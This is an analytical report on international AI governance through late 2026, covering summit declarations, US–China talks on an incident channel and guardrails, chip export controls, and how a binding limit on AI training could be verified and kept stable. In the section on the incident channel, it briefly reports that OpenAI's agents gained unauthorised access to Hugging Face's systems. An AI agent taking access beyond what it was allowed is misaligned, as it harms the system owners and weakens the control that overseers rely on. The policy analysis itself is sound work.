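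The hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris shifted the emphasis to investment and access. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that set no risk thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security.

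At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration built on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it imposed no binding rules.

Governments discuss military AI at separate summits. The February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced principles on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of about 85 participating states endorsed them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments there were caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

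| Round | Subject of the text | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military), February 2023 | A call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier risks and joint research | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Work on risk thresholds | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | A more detailed blueprint | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
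| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Principles on responsibility, testing and oversight | Declined | Endorsed | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

None of these texts is a treaty, so endorsing one does not create even the weak duty that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention places on signatories. All three governments endorsed the same text only three times, and those texts called for very little. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since shallow promises are the easiest to accept.

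### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Neither can impose limits on states or firms. The panel summarises evidence on the opportunities and risks of AI but does not prescribe policy, and its work excludes military uses. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

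In February 2026, 117 states in the Assembly voted to approve the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers.

China has meanwhile been building its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed its founding agreement in Beijing on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai two weeks earlier. None of these agreements is known to limit anyone's AI models.

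### Which governments changed position

Declining to sign a new text is not the same as reneging on an earlier one. The clearest example is Britain, which refused to sign the Paris statement, objecting that it was too weak on security, but never disowned the declaration it had written at Bletchley. China's refusals in Seoul do not contradict its earlier endorsements either, since signing the new texts would have meant agreeing to more.

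The American position did change. The United States endorsed the first two military texts and declined the third. It also let the General Assembly create the scientific panel without a vote, then voted against appointing its members six months later. The first shift followed a change of president, which fits the third explanation, but the second happened under one president. However, not objecting to a text adopted by consensus is a weak form of acceptance, and the United States had made clear in between that it disliked UN governance of AI.

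The lapse that looks most like reneging involved many governments. The ministers in Seoul had aimed to prepare proposals on risk thresholds for the Paris summit. In Paris, governments neither adopted thresholds nor formally dropped the goal. A government can easily back out of a goal like this because doing so requires no vote or letter.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another for two years (肖, 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they recommend delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts.

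Talks resumed when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

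Both governments also used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" at the May summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their official accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. The White House presented a list of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Similar differences appeared in each later round of talks on AI.

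#### The September agreement

The new dialogue held its first session in September, just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

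China's government confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". However, Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording. The term matters little, but the episode shows that one government may present a position as joint when the other has only declined to dispute it.

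Trump made clear at the time that he had not accepted a limit. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. He estimated the American lead at a year or more.

#### What an incident channel needs

Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. OpenAI's agents had gained such access to Hugging Face's systems in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution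 expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

An invented example shows why two rivals might use such a channel even if they don't trust each other. Suppose an AI agent from one country disables a hospital's computers in the other. If the first government says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the second will mistake the incident for an attack and retaliate, causing the first a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from silence is therefore 10. If reporting the incident prevents the misunderstanding but reveals technical details, at a loss of 4, the government will report it. For a minor incident with a 2% chance of the same retaliation, the expected loss from silence is only 2, so the government will keep quiet.

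The channel should therefore work best for the incidents most likely to start a crisis, provided the country receiving the reports believes them. It would not restrict what either country builds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

#### Testing before release

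Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying the two governments expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the incident channel as agreed, but the testing exchange only as expected. ifeng's Chinese-language report of the same event, *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), also presented the exchange as an American hope.

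Exchanging practices, even if it happens, is a much weaker step than requiring tests, because two governments could compare methods for years without obliging any developer to delay a model. But a shared method would make a later requirement easier to write, just as the earlier technical work on autonomous weapons made definitions easier to write.

### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Chinese account published the same day, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It quotes Trump as wanting more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI alone. The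 Chinese account does not mention guardrails, model testing or the incident channel.

Trump told NBC that day that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day, in Washington, he announced that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." He did not say what they would restrict, who would negotiate them or by when, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

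Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second limit is much narrower, and might allow an autonomous drone to pick out and destroy a single truck, which the first would forbid. That same week, American delegates in Geneva were resisting a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

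No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed, in writing | Agreed, in writing |
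| Incident channel | Agreed, in writing | Agreed, in writing |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected (Bessent's speech) | Absent from the Shenzhen account |
| Joint guardrails | Announced orally by Trump | Absent; Xi called for human control of AI in general |
| Humans in military decisions | Announced orally by Bessent | Absent; no mention of military uses |

Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both governments' written accounts. China has not denied the rest, perhaps because it considers "joint guardrails" a fair name for the human control Xi called for, or because it is waiting to learn what Trump meant.

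Trump nonetheless changed position, accepting limits in principle two months after ruling out brakes. Most of the reversals described so far went in the opposite direction. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure over a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. New evidence of danger may have persuaded him, as it persuaded OpenAI, though nothing published shows that it did. He still opposed international regulation, telling the Shenzhen summit that the United States rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but a deal between two governments would be compatible with that.

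### The chip rule of the same week

On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule on the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Earlier rules already restricted the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. The new rule covers companies that rent computing power from data centres in other countries. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

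A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. That is roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster by frontier AI standards. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

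The bureau that issued the rule says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale took this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore leading the AI talks with China while his department tightened controls on China.

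The rule was not reneging, because the published terms of the September agreement contained nothing about chips. MacCarthy and Schonander had also advised keeping export controls out of the dialogue. But the rule affects what each side can expect from a limit. If the controls work, the American lead will grow, and a limit that holds both countries where they are will look worse to Beijing each year. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

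### From Shenzhen to Miami

Trump and Xi have another chance to specify the guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). No draft text on AI had been published by early December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda. This makes a deal between the two presidents more likely than a wider declaration. Anything they announce would be an agreement in principle unless they also started work on a treaty or another binding instrument.

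If governments renege mainly because they fear a rival will cheat, both will probably build the incident channel quickly, since it leaves neither exposed to cheating by the other. They will probably hesitate once someone proposes a rule that would slow development, and then argue about how fast each could detect a violation and who must stop first. The dispute over timing could be severe, because Trump believes the United States is ahead and wants to stay there, while McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government may therefore suspect that the other wants guardrails mainly to protect its lead or to catch up.

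Fear of exposing secrets should appear earlier, in the talks on testing. The two governments could share general methods fairly safely, but detailed results could help a rival, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's evidence. If this explanation is right, officials will share methods but refuse to share results, and they will dispute how much a notification must contain. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

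American domestic politics makes a quick deal with China easier to reach than a lasting one. Trump, who has two years left in office, can agree to guardrails without the Senate, but his successor could drop them just as easily. In Shenzhen he told Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A treaty would bind later presidents more firmly, but it would need 67 votes in the Senate, while China's leaders face no comparable vote. In June one senator's office circulated an article in which a House committee chairman called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026)). Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, instead wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

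The explanation based on opponents changing votes applies less here, because a negotiation between two governments has no coalition to break. Issue linkage could still matter. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, and China can restrict exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. If China asks for looser chip controls in return for guardrails, AI safety will become one item in a trade bargain and may fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

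If either government is negotiating only for the benefits of being in talks, announcements will continue without an agreed text. China would gain time and give Washington a reason to postpone further chip controls, and Trump could point to a success abroad. An easy test is to ask both governments to name the offices that will run the incident channel and to hold a drill. Neither step would expose secrets or slow anyone's research, so a government negotiating in good faith would have little reason to keep putting them off.

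On the managerial view, the modest start is a strength, as it was for the ozone treaties. Governments acting in good faith should now require their companies to report serious incidents, agree on a threshold, and add rules as they learn from the reports. This process is slow for a technology that improves within months, and AI has no equivalent of the CFC substitutes that persuaded DuPont to support limits.

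The incident channel is the part of the 2026 agreements most likely to be put into practice, since every explanation except insincerity predicts that both governments will want it. Because they would both want it, its success would be little evidence of whether they would accept a limit. The guardrails will be a better test, but only once a draft prohibits something that one of the two countries would otherwise do.

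## What would make a limit on advanced AI hold

A binding limit on AI would have to prohibit something specific, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying. Software is easy to copy, so most proposals limit the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of computing used to train one. Governments could also require tests before a model's release.

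### What governments could limit and check

#### Chips and data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to find out where chips are. Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This requires no new technology but is awkward if the chips are at a military site. The other way is to have each chip answer signals from servers at known places, so that the delay in its replies shows roughly how far away it is. This reveals only a general location, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

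New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips that buyers already own are harder to account for. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

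Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a government hid a site, other governments could not rule out one with even 100,000 chips. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

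#### Training compute

Researchers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

A data centre's operator could show that it is keeping such a limit by logging what its chips do and proving that the log accounts for their working hours. Inspectors would check the log by rerunning a sample of the work. They would need the developer's code and data for this, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning the work in a neutral data centre that both sides have examined.

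Other methods reveal less. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, which produces a rhythm in a data centre's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that caught most disguised training runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but that disguise required 93% more computing. Governments could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could run models for users but not efficiently train a large model together.

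Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious system. Each AI chip would sit beside a secure processor in a tamper-proof case. The processor could report what the chip was doing or stop it from doing forbidden work. It could also prove compliance with a rule without revealing the model, and expose a violation almost immediately. Each side would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness, so rival blocs might each supply a processor and require the two to agree.

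Few of these tools are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard governments would need. Harack and colleagues think governments cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

Whistleblowers could help sooner. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

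#### Tests before release

If a limit requires tests, other governments need to know that the model a developer tested is the one it uses. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only approved code, which could confirm this without exposing the model. The test results may still be sensitive, since a rival can learn from them which weapons or cyberattacks a model makes possible.

The larger problem is that the model already exists by the time anyone tests it for release. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A developer could secretly use an untested model for its own research. If the model proved dangerous, a government could delete it but not prove to others that no copies remained.

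The table gives rough judgements of how long each kind of violation might go undetected once a monitoring system was in place.

| Violation | Likely detection lag | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training in a monitored data centre | Days | A disguise that the sensors' designers did not foresee |
| Removal of declared chips | Days to weeks | Long gaps between inspections |
| A hidden site with more than 10,000 chips | Months | Deliberate concealment |
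| A smaller hidden site | Years, or never | A shortage of informants |
| Secret use of an untested model | Months, or never | Staff loyalty to the developer |

Whether a delay in detecting violations is acceptable also depends on how quickly a cheat could complete a training run that exceeds the limit. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. It would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, a month to perform 10²⁵ and eight years to perform 10²⁷. A higher limit therefore gives inspectors much more time to find a hidden site, but it permits much more powerful models.

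### How soon others would have to notice

With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the restraint condition holds for detection lags of up to six quarters if the payoff from cheating alone is 5, but only up to two quarters if it is 9. These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody knows what a government would gain from secretly training a stronger model.

Both lags apply if the cheater loses its whole lead once others discover the violation. The table shows how the lags shrink if the cheater keeps part of that lead.

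| Cheat's quarterly payoff after discovery | Longest tolerable lag if cheating alone pays 5 | Longest tolerable lag if it pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 6 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 2 | 3 quarters | 1 quarter |
| 2.5 | 2 quarters | Less than 1 quarter |
| 3 or more | None | None |

At 3, the cheat does as well as under mutual restraint, so the limit depends on preventing violations.

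A lead in AI could last if stronger models help build their successors. In October 2026, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. At that pace, a party that broke the limit could gain in three months a lead that would have taken six months a year earlier. But fast progress can also help the party that kept to the limit catch up, particularly if the other's methods leak.

Progress in algorithms makes hidden sites more useful too. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A site with that many chips could be too small for satellites to find.

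#### Would early detection make a deal stable?

Aarne and Petrie argue that verified agreements are more stable because a state that sees a violation early can start racing before the cheat gets far ahead. They compare agreements in which chips only report what they are doing with agreements in which chips block forbidden work and no government can change the rules alone. Under the second kind, a government that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race while its rival's chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases. But if such an agreement collapsed, both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready for a dangerous race.

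Their model has two rivals, and keeping the deal is worth 1 to each. Let U be the value of winning an AI race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and p the chance that the first to defect would otherwise win. Losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Keeping the deal is better if

**U(1 − d)p < 1.**

If U, the value of winning, is 1.5 and d is 10%, the deal holds as long as p, the cheat's chance of winning, is below 74%. Suppose the rivals start with even chances, and each month of undetected cheating adds 4 percentage points to the cheat's. The deal then holds if cheating is detected within about six months. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56% and cheating must be detected within about six weeks. If U is 3, cheating is the better choice even when the rival notices at once.

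So early detection can stabilise a deal only between governments that don't value winning too highly. A high risk of catastrophe helps, but less than Aarne and Petrie claim in one passage. They say that no lead gained by cheating can upset the deal if the chance of catastrophe, d, is greater than 1/U, where U is the value of winning. Their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. If winning is worth 3, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 67%, not 33%.

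They also concede that most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.4, the 74% threshold falls to 65%.

Early detection helps more when a government must consider that its rival may defect first. In the earlier case, U is 1.5, d is 10% and losing is worth 0. Suppose also that the rivals are equally likely to win if both defect at once. If the first to defect has a 70% chance of winning, a government should defect if it thinks its rival is more than 17% likely to do so. If faster detection cuts the first defector's chance to 55%, the government should keep the deal unless it thinks its rival is more than 79% likely to defect. Fast detection would let two governments that distrust each other keep a limit they both want.

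### Design choices and their conflicts

#### Small steps and protected secrets

Staged, reciprocal steps address the fear that a rival will break its promise, because each side can check on the other before giving up much. The United States and China could start with their incident channel, then register large data centres, then each allow sensors at one civilian site, and only then cap training. Working in stages would delay the cap, however, and if it took four years, the cap might have to cover sites too small to find.

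Managed access, which made inspections of chemical plants acceptable, addresses the fear that inspections will expose secrets. For AI, inspectors might measure only a data centre's power use. Scher suggests another version, in which an AI system searches a developer's code and reports only violations. But inspectors would have to trust that the system had checked the right code and that nobody had manipulated it.

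Inspectors who see less are generally easier to fool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends compensating with several largely independent methods, including security features in chips, external sensors and interviews with staff. If three methods each missed 30% of violations independently, all three would miss fewer than 3%. The benefit would be smaller if one trick could defeat all of them.

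#### Approval at home and a quick vote

Governments can reduce the risk of involuntary defection by winning approval at home before they sign. For example, Congress could authorise monitoring of American data centres on condition that China accepted the same terms. A law would also offer some protection against the risk that a state's intentions change with its leaders or its power, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls type shift. But once legislators have approved exact terms, negotiators have little room to bargain, and the other side can learn from the debate which concessions legislators would accept.

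A short gap between approval and adoption would give opponents less time to change votes; in the shipping talks, they had six months. But legislatures and smaller states also need time to study a text, so a short gap would make it harder to seek approval at home unless the domestic review came first. Governments could circulate a nearly final draft, consult at home for a year, and then approve and adopt it at the same meeting. Opponents could still lobby during that year, but they would not have a recorded vote showing whom to target.

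#### Which states have to join

If a treaty can enter into force once a few key states ratify it, legislatures in other states cannot delay it. Suppose each state has an independent 95% chance of ratifying. The chance that all required states ratify would be 77% for a treaty that requires five, compared with 10% for the nuclear test ban, which requires 44.

The five for AI might be the United States and China, home to the leading developers, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, home to crucial chip suppliers. China claims Taiwan and would probably refuse to accept it as a party. Negotiators might instead have to bind TSMC through contracts or export licences, which would be easier to change than a treaty.

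A small group can also agree on a deeper limit. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, compares deep climate agreements among a few countries with shallow ones among many. In his model, countries that choose their own contributions promise less, but more of them join, and their pledges are easier to sustain without penalties. The shallow agreement works better when many countries could contribute but few would join any agreement. Only a few countries can train frontier models today, which favours a deep agreement between them. As training needs less computing, more countries will be able to do it, and governments may have to accept a broader and weaker limit.

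Rewarding members and penalizing outsiders addresses the suspicion that some governments are negotiating without meaning to be bound. Members could receive chips, access to advanced models and help with monitoring, and would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. The ozone treaty used a similar mix of aid and trade limits. However, inspectors would have to track every chip given as a reward, and Harack and colleagues note that the country sending it must also accept the risk of misuse. Penalties for outsiders can also pressure a government into signing a limit that it does not intend to keep.

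#### Changing the limit and leaving it

A fixed cap on training would soon be out of date, because the same capability would take fewer operations to reach. After one year, parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ operations to between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²³ to keep that capability out of reach. Letting parties adjust the cap by vote, as the Montreal Protocol allows, would avoid ratifying each change. But legislatures would have to approve the treaty without knowing its future limits, which makes domestic approval harder. A treaty might reduce this problem by allowing votes on cuts of up to tenfold a year and requiring ratification for anything larger.

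Voting is also awkward among two or three great powers, because any one of them can block every adjustment if each has a veto, and two can outvote the third if none does. Aarne and Petrie consider rules built into the chips, which would expire unless the members renewed them and so put pressure on everyone to agree. But a government that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could then shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to renew the rules.

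An exit clause that requires notice and stated reasons lets a government that regrets joining leave instead of cheating, and gives the others time to prepare. Governments may also be more willing to join a treaty they can leave. But the clause weakens each party's commitment, since every party knows that the others can leave. The notice period should be at least as long as the other parties would need to restart their own programmes. Inspections must continue until the period ends, or the departing state could use the time to build a lead.

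### The case against a binding limit

#### The leader would lose its advantage

A country that is ahead in AI gives up more than its rivals if everyone stops, and Trump has said that China wants a limit because it is behind. China is suspicious of American proposals too. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Beijing naturally sees them as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At the Geneva meeting in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Yet that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, which probably didn't require either to give up an advantage it wanted.

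Supporters of a limit can reply that a lead is worth less if the race is dangerous. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.08 from racing and 1 from the deal. A concession worth more than 0.08 would make the deal better. If the chance of catastrophe rose above 17%, the leader would prefer the deal even without a concession.

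Patell and Guest add that a rival which expects the leader to threaten its survival might attack first, as in Powell's model. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival. But the gains from dominance could be larger than any penalty for breaking that promise. A limit on what either country builds would not rely on promises about how they would use their power, but it would need far more intrusive checks.

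Whether the lost advantage is a good reason to refuse a limit depends mainly on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe and how much winning is worth. A government that sees little danger and values winning very highly would be consistent in refusing.

#### Nobody can inspect an idea

Governments can count chips, but they cannot easily detect when researchers find a better algorithm. Scher reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster that small. If secret research continued, a cap on computing would restrict capabilities less and less.

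Scher's main reply is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips to attract attention. Frontier AI also depends on a fairly small group of specialists, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 ways to monitor restricted research, including interviews, resident auditors and short-notice searches. Making the research illegal would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative.

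These replies are weaker if AI systems do the research, because a system is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The objection is therefore much stronger against a lasting cap on computing alone than against a short pause.

#### Large companies and governments could gain too much power

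A cap on training could protect the companies that already have the strongest models, because newcomers could not train anything larger. It could also give governments more control over who may use powerful computers. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

They recommend monitoring only those who use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most universities and new companies. They also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Governments could also apply the required tests to existing models, so that established companies do not escape the rules. But as algorithms improve, inspectors will have to monitor smaller users. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would already monitor clusters of 16 H100s, which a university department might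 own.

Supporters of a limit can answer that waiting also has risks, some of them permanent. Barnett thinks governments could later overcome company lobbying or a rival's refusal of inspections, but could hardly undo the discovery of better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. He recommends keeping the option of a limit open while chips are still concentrated in relatively few data centres. Registering those chips and developing sensors would cost far less than a cap and would not oblige anyone to adopt one. Opponents can fairly reply that governments with a monitoring system may be tempted to use it for other purposes.
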